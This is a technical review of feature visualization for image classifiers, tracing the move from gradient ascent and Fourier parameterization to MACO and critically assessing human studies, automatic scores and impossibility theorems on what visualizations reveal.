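# MACO and later attempts to make feature visualizations more faithful

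## How feature visualization works and what the first human tests found

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher chooses one part of a trained network, and a program alters an image, usually starting from random noise, until that part responds very strongly. The result may look like fur, a wheel, or nothing recognizable, and the researcher interprets it as showing what that part responds to. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation maximization, and over the next decade it became one of the most popular tools for explaining image classifiers.

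Experiments with human participants, from 2020 on, found the images less helpful than many researchers had assumed. Several groups have since tried to repair the method. One result is MACO, a 2023 technique that fixes part of the image's statistics in advance. The central issue is faithfulness, which means how closely a visualization reflects what the network responds to, rather than how natural or readable it looks.

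### Units, activations and gradient ascent

Most of this work concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Each number is the activation of one neuron. The last layer outputs one score per class, such as "bell pepper" or "volcano", which a function called softmax turns into probabilities. A visualization can target a neuron, a whole channel, a class score, or a direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. "Unit" refers to any of these.

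The choice of optimization target affects the image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better images from class scores than from class probabilities in *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard recipe. The usual explanation is that a program can raise one class's probability by lowering the other classes' scores, though Olah and his colleagues thought the softmax function might just be harder to optimize through.

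The main argument for feature visualization is that an optimized image should contain only what drives the unit. Olah and colleagues describe this as separating the causes of a unit's behavior from things that merely accompany the causes. Natural exemplars, the real photographs that activate a unit most, can leave the two mixed together. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, nobody can tell from the photograph whether the bird or the branch matters, as Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*.

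Write a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on an image x. The program looks for

x* = argmax a(x),

the image at which a is highest. The network's weights stay frozen. Backpropagation, the procedure that also trains networks, gives the gradient ∂a/∂x: for every pixel, how much a small change in its value would raise the activation. The program takes a step of size ε along the gradient and repeats:

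x ← x + ε ∂a(x)/∂x

Nothing guarantees the highest peak. The loop climbs whichever one is near its starting point.

### Why plain ascent gives noise

Without added constraints, the loop produces speckle. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes runs that maximized class probabilities and quickly passed 99.99% confidence with images no person could recognize. The patterns are mostly high-frequency, meaning that brightness rises and falls within a few pixels. They are closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs that a classifier gets wrong because of changes too small to see.

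Researchers have offered partial explanations for why fine detail dominates. Olah and colleagues partly blame the layers that shrink the grid by skipping or merging positions, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) found that among the edge filters in the first layer, the five with the lowest frequency had an average activation of 90, while the five with the highest frequency averaged 5.4. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds probably needs larger weights on the less active, high-frequency filters. These weights also multiply the gradient passed back to the pixels, so fine detail changes fastest. They called this hypothesis tentative, and two years later Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the effect.

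### The early repairs and their costs

The standard remedy adds a penalty:

x* = argmax L(x) − λR(x)

L is the quantity to maximize, usually the activation; R is a regularizer that is large for unnatural images; and λ sets the balance between them. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues interpret this probabilistically. If p(x) is the probability that x is a natural image, R approximates −log p(x), and gradient ascent without a regularizer treats all images as equally likely. On this view, every method for making the images more natural is a guess at p(x), and the early guesses were crude.

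Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, penalized total variation, the differences between neighboring pixels. Up to a constant, and summing over rows v, columns u and color channels, their regularizer is

R(x) = Σ [ (x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))² ]^(β/2)

With β = 1, the penalty for going from dark to light depends on the total change, not on how abrupt it is. The program therefore lowers the penalty by concentrating sharp changes around tiny regions, which appear as spikes in the image. Setting β to 1.5 or 2 removes the spikes but blurs the image.

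Yosinski and colleagues got a similar effect by blurring the image every few steps. They also shrank all pixel values slightly at each step and set unimportant pixels to zero. To choose how strongly to apply these operations, they tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the results and kept four. The four combinations produced different images for the same "gorilla" unit. Some were rich in fine detail, some were coarse, and some were only sparse outlines. The procedure provides no way to determine which image is closest to what the network computes.

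Olah and colleagues note that blurring and total variation remove real edges along with the noise. These methods also correct only local statistics. Early visualizations of the "bell pepper" unit showed bits of pepper scattered over the frame. The network may have learned only shiny green skin, or changing pixels one by one may make many fragments easier to build than one whole pepper.

With random transformations, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image a little before each step, so it maximizes the average of L over many small distortions. A speckle pattern that raises L only at one exact alignment no longer scores well. Engineers at Google used random shifts, called jitter, in 2015. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that jitter gave larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier.

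Olah and colleagues combined such transformations with a new parameterization, that is, a new set of variables through which to optimize the image. Any image is a sum of waves, with low frequencies for broad shading and high frequencies for detail, and the Fourier transform F converts pixels into coefficients, one per wave. In the Fourier method the program optimizes the coefficients z and recovers the image as

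x = F⁻¹(w · z),

where the weights w boost the low frequencies. Neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated and Fourier coefficients much less so, which makes the search easier. A further change of variables does the same for the color channels. The published recipe runs for 2,560 steps. At each one the program pads the image, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding.

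The change of variables leaves every image possible but alters which directions the optimizer moves in quickly, and so which peak it ends on. The researchers who introduced it could not say whether that counts as regularization. The images kept improving with more steps, which suggested that the method merely sped up the optimization, but it also reduced high frequencies when every other regularizer was switched off.

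Researchers can also change the network instead of the image. Adversarially robust models are trained partly on images altered to fool them, and high-frequency patterns appear less often in their visualizations. *Sensory Optimization* (2019) reproduces class images from a robust ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections between layers. The program that made them started from random images with the broad statistics of training photographs and needed no image generator. The drawback is that a picture from a robust network is evidence about that network, while most networks that people want to explain had ordinary training.

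### Learned priors

The most realistic images came from a learned prior, a generative model that keeps the result looking like a photograph. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator G that turns a code y of 4,096 numbers into an image. Its training was partly that of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network tries to tell generated images from real ones. Instead of pixels, the program optimizes the code:

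y* = argmax a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

It can therefore reach only images that G can generate. The output looked far better than that of earlier methods, showing whole table lamps and birds instead of fragments.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the generator was imposing its own look on the images. They trained three networks on 2,000 classes each, 1,000 of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of doctored ones. The doctored photographs had their quarters shuffled in the first network, their color channels swapped in the second, and were blurred in the third. With the same generator throughout, the units for doctored classes produced cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out detail, so the generator does not entirely determine how the images look. This is good evidence, but it is limited because the distortions were large and uniform across each class, and all three networks shared the architecture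 of CaffeNet, the classifier whose features the generator had learned to turn back into images. Image quality fell on GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network, and on a 50-layer ResNet. Three years later, in a survey, Nguyen and two colleagues who had worked on the generator or on earlier visualizations still warned that a powerful prior raises the risk of misleading pictures, since a feature may come from the prior or from the network.

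Penalties, transformations and the Fourier method add little to the image themselves, but they stopped working as networks grew. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) introduced MACO in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They report that the Fourier method fails on modern architectures however many transformations one adds. The method's images for a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. They had not seen this excess with older networks such as VGG. A generator gives readable images even for these architectures, but then no one can separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

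### Choosing between two photographs

All of these judgments came from looking at the pictures. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) instead tested whether the pictures let people predict which images would activate a channel. They used InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and made their visualizations with the Fourier method. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least. They had to pick which of two new photographs also activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

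In the main experiment, ten participants who knew CNNs judged 45 channels. They were right 82% of the time with visualizations as references and 92% of the time with natural exemplars, which the researchers had included as a baseline. With natural exemplars they were also more confident and, on average, 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for visualizations and 91% for natural exemplars. Showing only one strongly activating image lowered these scores to about 65% and 73%. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not do reliably better on channels hand-picked for their readable visualizations than on random ones.

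One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test items are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural inputs. That seems right, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a participant can match test photographs to reference photographs by overall resemblance without learning which part of the scene the unit responds to. If every reference photograph shows a bird on a branch, a participant can succeed by choosing the test photograph that looks most similar, whether the unit detects birds or branches. The test items also came from the two extremes of the activation range, which makes the task about as easy as it can be and leaves out intermediate activations.

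### The occlusion task

Such comments from reviewers and audiences led the same group to run a second test. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the claim that optimized images isolate what causes a unit to respond. The group reasoned that someone who knows this cause can predict what happens when part of the image is removed.

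The researchers sampled units of InceptionV1. For each unit, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered in a flat color. In one copy the square sat where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Crowdworkers saw nine reference images and chose the copy that activated the unit more. Each crowdworker saw only one kind of reference image, and the researchers kept 50 people per kind in the analysis.

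People chose correctly 68% of the time with feature visualizations (the paper's results section gives 67%) and 60% of the time without references. Accuracy was 66 to 67% with natural exemplars, with a mixture of exemplars and visualizations, and with exemplars blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The only statistically significant differences were between the group without references and the other groups.

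People scored that 60% without knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stays more visible scored 63%. People scored about five points above this rule with the visualizations, and nearly as far above it with ordinary photographs.

The task has a low ceiling, though. The two lead authors, who had designed it, took the test themselves and scored 69% with visualizations and 73% with exemplars. If people with that much practice score so close to the other participants, the test leaves little room to detect a better method, and with error margins of three to four points, a small advantage could go unnoticed. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since it may cover both the eye and half the face when the question is which of the two matters. Still, for these units, the result rules out the large advantage that the argument about causes had led people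 to expect.

Both experiments used the network on which Olah and colleagues had demonstrated the Fourier method, so the method's trouble with deeper architectures cannot explain the scores. The remaining explanations are that the images misrepresent the units, or that they represent them correctly in a form people cannot read. Neither task can distinguish between the two, but Borowski and colleagues report a relevant measurement in their appendix. The synthetic images activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the most activating photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the level photographs reach, the images were pale and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Recognizable content appeared only at activations far above those of the photographs compared.

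## MACO: fixing an image's magnitude and optimizing its phase

Fel and colleagues measured excess fine detail in the Fourier method's images for vision transformers, using ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and designed MACO to remove it. They suggest that the weights w, which boost low frequencies, may stop working in very deep networks, so high frequencies eventually get through.

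MACO therefore takes the strength of each frequency out of the optimizer's hands.

### How the method works

The Fourier method stores each coefficient as a + ib and lets the program change both numbers. MACO writes the same coefficient in polar form:

z = r e^(iφ)

The magnitude r is the strength of the wave, and the phase φ is its position. With r fixed, the program can only move each coefficient around a circle of radius r.

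The value of r comes from photographs. For each frequency, it is the average magnitude over ImageNet, r = E[|F(x)|], which researchers need to compute only once. The program then looks for

φ* = argmax E[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r e^(iφ)))) ]

and the finished image is x* = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ*)). Here τ is a random distortion with two parts. The program adds uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1, then cuts out a random crop, on average a quarter of the image, and enlarges it. It takes 256 steps. The Fourier method needed ten kinds of transformation in the same comparison. MACO also has half as many variables to optimize, and it needs neither a penalty weight λ nor a frequency booster w.

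Fel and colleagues justify optimizing phase by citing five psychophysics studies for the claim that people recognize objects by phase and not by magnitude. The literature is less uniform than that, since the title of one of the five, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorization "an amplitude-based process", and amplitude means magnitude.

MACO also produces a transparency map, which fades out the parts of the image that matter little to the unit. To find the gradient for the phases, backpropagation first has to find the gradient for the pixels:

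∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂x)(∂x/∂φ)

The program saves the pixel gradients ∂L/∂x at every step and averages them at the end to make a transparency map. Regions with large average gradients stay opaque. Making the map takes almost no extra computation, since the program needs these gradients anyway.

### What the constraint allows

The Fourier transform of a four-sample signal has four coefficients, Z₀ to Z₃. Z₀ is the sum of the samples, and Z₂ describes the fastest wave, which changes sign at every sample.

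| Signal | Z₀, Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ | Magnitudes | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| [0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5] | 1, 1, −1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, π, 0 |

The signals look nothing alike, but they differ only in the phase of Z₂. Suppose a unit computes a(x) = x₀ + x₁ − x₂ + x₃. Its activation is 1 for the single spike and 2 for the other signal, so a program that can change only phases can double the activation by turning Z₂ halfway around its circle. It can't go above 2, because fixed magnitudes keep the sum of the squared samples at 1, and no signal with that sum produces a higher activation. If the program could also change magnitudes, it could reach 4 by doubling every sample of the second signal.

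Fixing an image's magnitudes prevents the program from raising the activation by adding contrast or fine detail. It also sets how strongly pixels a given distance apart correlate, on average across the image. Phase determines where edges and shapes fall, and the constraint leaves it free.

An image therefore needs roughly natural magnitudes to look like a photograph, but they aren't enough. Random phases satisfy the constraint just as well, and they produce cloudy texture with no objects in it. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how to test methods that score the importance of pixels, even uses MACO's constraint to make images without content. It keeps the magnitudes fixed and searches for phases that minimize the activations just before the network's last layer. So Fel and colleagues overstate the constraint's effect when they write that it ensures that the images lie in the space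 of natural images.

The constraint can also be too tight. Individual photographs depart from the average, as when a close-up of a zebra has extra energy at the frequency of its stripes. A MACO image for a stripe detector can't have that extra energy, even if the detector responds strongly to it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) offers some evidence of a related problem. Its method starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever drives the chosen unit. When the researchers tried MACO for this, with r taken from the starting photograph, the results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with the Fourier method. They judged MACO "over-constrained" for the purpose and used the Fourier method instead. However, they tested on InceptionV1, where the Fourier method already worked well.

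### Scores for naturalness and transfer

Fel and colleagues proposed three automatic scores and computed them on 500 visualizations per network, each for a different ImageNet class. The networks were a standard vision transformer (ViT), FlexiViT (a transformer that accepts several patch sizes), and ResNetV2 (a revised ResNet). They compared MACO with the Fourier method and with optimizing the pixels under the same ten transformations.

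- The plausibility score is a distance between a visualization and real photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. Lower is better.
- FID compares the whole set of visualizations with a set of photographs, using features from another classifier, Inception v3. Lower is better here too.
- Transferability is the share of visualizations that other classifiers assign to the intended class. The table averages it over the six classifiers they used.

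| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier method | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier method | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transferability | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier method | 40% | 40% | 38% |

MACO scores best in every comparison, but by very different margins. The largest improvement is in transferability, where MACO leads with all six classifiers on all three networks. Its narrowest lead is 48% to 37%, when MobileNet classifies the ViT images. FID falls by only 6 to 8% on the two transformers and by less than 2% on ResNetV2, the network with the largest gain in transferability. By this measure, MACO's images are still nearly as far from photographs as the Fourier method's.

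None of the scores measures faithfulness. Plausibility and FID reward resemblance to ImageNet photographs, which favors MACO because it takes its magnitudes from ImageNet. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of the benchmark because a generator would inevitably get a better FID, in effect conceding that a good FID can come from something other than the network under study. Transferability is more informative, since it at least shows that the images contain evidence of the right class. But it penalizes images that show a quirk only one network has, and such quirks are among the main things people hope to find with feature visualization.

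### Which parts of MACO do the work

Fel and colleagues ran an ablation study of MACO on FlexiViT, removing parts of the method one after another to see what each contributes. The scores below are on a different scale from those above (complete MACO has a plausibility score of 572 here and 1473 there), so they can only be compared with each other. Each MACO row also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

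| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

The fourth row is MACO with only its central idea, the fixed magnitude. Its FID of 324.5 is worse than the 312.5 of the equally stripped-down Fourier method, although its plausibility is slightly better. The table has no error margins, so the 12-point difference may be noise, but the table contains no evidence that fixing the magnitude improves FID by itself. The crops matter far more, since removing them worsens FID by 91 points, nearly twice the 48-point gap between the two complete methods.

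Fel and colleagues conclude that random transformations help the Fourier method less than they help MACO. They may be right, which would mean that the constraint and the crops work well together. But the two methods use different transformations, and perhaps MACO's crops would improve any method. Testing the Fourier method with MACO's crops and noise would have settled the question, but the table has no such row.

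Fel and colleagues do point out the trade-off in the last column, where the versions with the most natural images reach the lowest class scores. Crops and noise account for most of the drop, since MACO without them reaches 11.7, almost as high as the 12.4 reached without constraints. Natural-looking magnitudes alone evidently don't stop the program from finding images that strongly activate the network without resembling photographs.

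### The test with human participants

For the human test, Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion task of Zimmermann and colleagues. They recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance, which left 174. Of the four groups, one saw Fourier-method images, two saw MACO images (one with the transparency map and one without), and a control group saw no visualizations. Each person completed 57 trials, one for each of 19 class outputs, such as "broccoli" and "computer mouse", in each of three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a ViT).

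They moved one of the two covering squares, the one placed where it would lower the activation least. With class outputs, that place was often empty background, and in a pilot with 42 people, even those who saw no visualizations chose correctly 83% of the time. In the main study, they therefore placed this square over an object of another class or another part of the same object.

The results are differences in log-odds, where the odds are the number of right answers per wrong answer. Raising e to the power of each difference gives an odds ratio:

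| Comparison | Log-odds gain | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without the map, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with the map, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without the map, against the Fourier method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with the map, against the Fourier method | 0.43 | 1.5 |

All four differences are statistically significant. With an odds ratio of 2.5, someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right about 79% of the time with them. These results are much better evidence for MACO than the automatic scores. The transparency map didn't contribute to the improvement. People did slightly worse with the map than without it, though not significantly.

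Fel and colleagues go further and conclude that MACO helps people understand deeper models while the Fourier method does not. Their analysis only partly supports this. Subtracting the reported figures gives the Fourier method a gain of 0.26 over no images, an odds ratio of 1.3. The gain was not significant, but Zimmermann and colleagues had found a similar one, a rise from 60% to 68% that corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.4, so a small benefit remains quite possible. Fel and colleagues also chose a statistical model that assumes each method helps equally on all three networks, and a model that let the benefit vary fitted about equally well. The ViT was the hardest network to predict, but the study does not show that MACO's advantage grows with depth.

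The choice of units is a larger limitation, because class outputs have familiar names. A participant who recognizes broccoli in the visualization can choose the copy that shows more of it, and the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. A group that saw only class names would have tested this. Most units inside a network have no such name, and those are the units people need visualizations for.

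The study also had no group that saw natural exemplars. It shows that MACO is more useful than no visualization or the Fourier method, but Borowski and colleagues had found that ordinary photographs were also more useful than the Fourier method. It is still unknown whether MACO's images are more useful than photographs.

Later studies have made similar comparisons, but not this one. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, repeated the occlusion task with MACO and other methods but reported no results for photographs. *Feature Accentuation* included photographs in a test with 298 people and 50 units of InceptionV1. Participants were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the unit's most activating image crop, and 58.4% with an accentuated photograph. But the accentuated images were made with the Fourier method, and the researchers deliberately chose cases in which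 the most activating crop was a poor guide.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used MACO in a much larger study of six vision transformers, with 377 participants in the analysis. Participants had to locate or describe what a unit detects after seeing a MACO image, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of where the unit responded. They saw all of these together, so the results don't show how much the MACO image contributed.

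The same researchers found a flaw in Borowski and colleagues' task of choosing between two photographs. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT, apparently because people could use the least activating images to rule out the wrong answer. A fair comparison between MACO and photographs would have to prevent this.

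### Stated limits and use with concepts

Fel and colleagues write that realistic images are not necessarily effective explanations, and that their automatic scores do not show whether the images help people. They also acknowledge the result on natural exemplars. They concede that a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, meaning something irrelevant that the network has learned to rely on. MACO's constraint rules out such departures, which would also lower an image's scores.

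They recommend using feature visualization alongside other tools. Their website, Lens, does this by combining MACO with *CRAFT* (2022), a method for finding the concepts a network uses. For each ImageNet class, CRAFT takes the images that a ResNet50 assigns to the class and factorizes their activations into a small set of directions, which it treats as concepts. MACO then makes an image that matches each direction. According to the Serre Lab's *LENS Project*, the site shows the ten most important concepts for each of the 1,000 classes. For "espresso" they include black coffee, foam, latte art and the handle of the cup, which the site labels a bias. The LENS Project's *LENS Method* defines a concept's importance as its share of the total class score over the images assigned to that class.

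Clicking a MACO image shows the photograph crops that most activate the concept. Fel and colleagues added the crops to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects in an ambiguous picture. For example, a visitor who thinks a visualization shows a cup handle can check whether the crops contain handles.

Other uses lack such a check. In feature inversion, the program searches for an image that produces the same activations as a given photograph, and anything missing from the result is supposed to be information the network discarded. With MACO, some of the differences must come from the fixed magnitudes, which are not those of the photograph. Fel and colleagues also interpret "phantom objects" in some ViT visualizations as a sign that the network ignores hue, which they attribute to the altered images used in its training, but they report no experiment that tests this interpretation.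 *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) removes the human viewer. Its program selects the neurons that contributed most to a prediction and uses MACO to make one image that activates them all, which is then the basis for a written description. If the image misrepresents those neurons, the description may be wrong too.

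## Whether networks process these images as they process photographs

A visualization can look natural and still reveal little about how a network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with experiments and proofs in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first posted the paper in June 2023, days before MACO appeared, and used the Fourier method in their experiments.

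Geirhos and colleagues first show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that a unit's visualization shows almost anything, even the Mona Lisa, while the network classifies photographs nearly as well as before. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) find that retraining can also falsify visualizations. They report preliminary evidence that this extends to MACO, and advise checking a unit's natural exemplars. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using exemplars, but note that other researchers have manipulated those as well. They conclude that a regulator who did not train a model should not rely on feature visualization to audit it.

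The altered networks prove that a unit's response to optimized images can be unrelated to its response to photographs. Most people who use the method have no reason to suspect tampering, but Geirhos and colleagues then looked for a similar mismatch in an ordinary network.

### The layer-by-layer test

If a visualization of the "cat" output shows what makes a network recognize cats, it should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as cat photographs do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1. They visualized class outputs because each is trained to respond to a known class, unlike units in the hidden layers.

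For each layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when both images rank the layer's neurons in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. They averaged it over three kinds of pairs:

- s_same, for two photographs of the same class
- s_diff, for two photographs of different classes
- s_vis, for a photograph and a visualization of the same class

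They then rescaled the result:

score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means that visualizations resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that the visualizations resemble them no more than photographs of some other class do. The researchers drew ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each, and compared a sample of the pairs, because comparing every pair in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years. They left out photographs that the network misclassified.

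The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, cat photographs had about as much in common with cat visualizations as with photographs of flowers or pizza. Two other measures of similarity showed the same pattern.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed simply because they differ from the network's training data. The researchers recomputed the photograph baselines with ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes, and with NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. An ordinary change of data does not explain the result, because same-class photographs in these sets still resembled each other far more than visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

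A test based on correlations is too weak to support the conclusion by Geirhos and colleagues that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Cat photographs also share sofas and lawns, and these similarities raise s_same. Olah and colleagues hoped that visualizations would show the cause of a response without whatever accompanies it, but such a visualization would score lower for leaving out the sofa. Geirhos and colleagues describe the opposite error. If every cow in the training data stands on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic picture of cows on grass would pass the test and still mislead people. They call passing the test necessary but not sufficient for trust, and the sofa example suggests that it may not be strictly necessary either. Still, missing backgrounds seem unlikely to account for a score near 0 in the middle layers, where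 units respond to textures and parts of objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualization method run this test. Fel and colleagues did not report it for MACO, and neither did Görgün and colleagues in the main text of *VITAL*, whose method matches the internal feature statistics of photographs. The closest substitute is the plausibility score, which also relies on intermediate layers. MACO scored better on it than the Fourier method, but Fel and colleagues give no scores for photographs, so readers can't tell whether MACO's images came close to real members of the class or were only closer than the Fourier method's. Until someone runs the test, it is only a guess that natural magnitudes help most in the early layers, which respond to edges and fine texture, and less in the middle layers, which depend more on shape and therefore on phase.

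### What the best image can guarantee

Even a visualization that passed might reveal little about the rest of a unit's behavior. Suppose two units have activations between 0 and 10, and both reach 10 on the same picture of a dog's face. Wheels activate one unit at 9 and the other at 0. A perfect visualization would be identical for both units, so a person who used it to predict their activation for wheels would be wrong by at least 4.5 for one of them. Such units are realistic, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

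Geirhos and colleagues turned this problem into a theorem. They treat a unit as a function f that gives every possible image an activation between 0 and 1, and they assume that visualization works perfectly and supplies four facts:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

These are the least and most activating images and their activations. A decoder D is any rule, in a person's head or in a program, that turns these facts into a prediction for every other image. One simple decoder always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max, and it is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for every decoder D and every unit f, there is another unit f′ of the same kind with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

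max |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2,

where the maximum is over all images x. No decoder can guarantee a smaller error than the midpoint rule. A second theorem extends this to an easier question, whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof needs only two simple functions. Between x_min and x_max, the first stays at the minimum until the halfway point and then rises to the maximum, while the second rises immediately and reaches the maximum by the halfway point. The functions share all four facts but differ by the full range at the halfway point, so any prediction there is wrong by at least half the range for one of them. A neural network can represent both functions exactly.

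Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little:

| What the user knows about the unit | Do the four facts guarantee good predictions? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No |
| It is monotonic, or made of straight pieces | No |
| It is convex (bowl-shaped) | No, though the guaranteed error may fall to a quarter of the range |
| Its activation changes no faster than a known rate L | Only for telling high from low, and only if L is small |
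| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) with several inputs | No, in the worst case |
| It is affine with one input, or constant | Yes, exactly |

These are worst-case results, and real units may be easier to predict. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' study guessed much better than chance when they were shown visualizations. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because a person's guesses may happen to suit the units that training produces, but the person can't know in advance which units those are. Whether training favors predictable units is an open question.

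They did test one prediction of the theory, that simpler units should be easier to understand. Using human results for 84 units of InceptionV1, they found that people did better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimization (a rank correlation of −0.36). The straightness of the whole optimization path had almost no correlation with how well people did (0.02). They call the evidence preliminary.

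### Whether a naturalness constraint escapes the theorem

The theorem covers an optimizer that can search all images, but MACO searches only those with fixed Fourier magnitudes. Geirhos and colleagues write that their results extend to many variants of the method, including natural exemplars, and that knowing even five or ten local maxima would not determine a function. They add that regularization could make affine units predictable. They do not analyze MACO's constraint, so the argument below is an inference, not a published result.

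Take a unit that computes a plain weighted sum of N samples. The Fourier transform of its weights has magnitudes |W_k| and phases ψ_k, and the activation on a signal with magnitudes r_k and phases φ_k is

a(x) = (1/N) Σ |W_k| r_k cos(φ_k − ψ_k)

With r_k fixed, the activation is highest when every φ_k equals ψ_k. The best image therefore reveals the phases of the unit's weights. It does not reveal their magnitudes, which determine how much the unit cares about each frequency. The four-sample unit from the explanation of MACO, a(x) = x₀ + x₁ − x₂ + x₃, has a partner with the same phases, b(x) = −0.5x₀ + 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 1.5x₃, which weights the fastest wave five times as heavily as the others:

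| Signal (all magnitudes equal 1) | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| [0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5], the best for both | 2 | 2 |
| [−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5], the worst for both | −2 | −2 |
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | 1 | −0.5 |

Ignoring crops and noise, MACO would produce the same image for both units. Yet the single spike, which also satisfies the constraint, is closer to the maximum for a and closer to the minimum for b. So the theorem still applies under the constraint, even for very simple units.

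Constraining the magnitudes has some benefit. Without the constraint, the best image for a weighted sum sets every pixel to its highest or lowest value, which shows only whether each weight is positive or negative. But the dog-and-wheel problem remains, because photographs of dogs and of wheels both have roughly natural magnitudes. Any constraint loose enough to allow both, including a perfect model of natural images, leaves the two units indistinguishable. A naturalness constraint may still improve people's predictions for the units in real networks, but only experiments can show whether it does.

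### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation*, by Chris Hamblin, Thomas Fel and three colleagues, offers a constructive reply. Instead of asking for a unit's best image, it asks what the unit responds to in one particular photograph x₀. The program starts from the Fourier coefficients of x₀ and looks for

z* = argmax E[ a(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ‖h(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Here h gives the activations of an early layer, and the penalty keeps them close to those of the original photograph. As in MACO, the random transformation τ crops the image and adds noise, but the crops can fall anywhere in the frame instead of favoring the center. Each step averages over 16 of these transformations and applies each one to both the altered image and the original. Small crops sharpen detail, but using only small ones fills the picture with tiny hallucinated objects, so the researchers mix sizes. They optimize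 magnitudes as well as phases.

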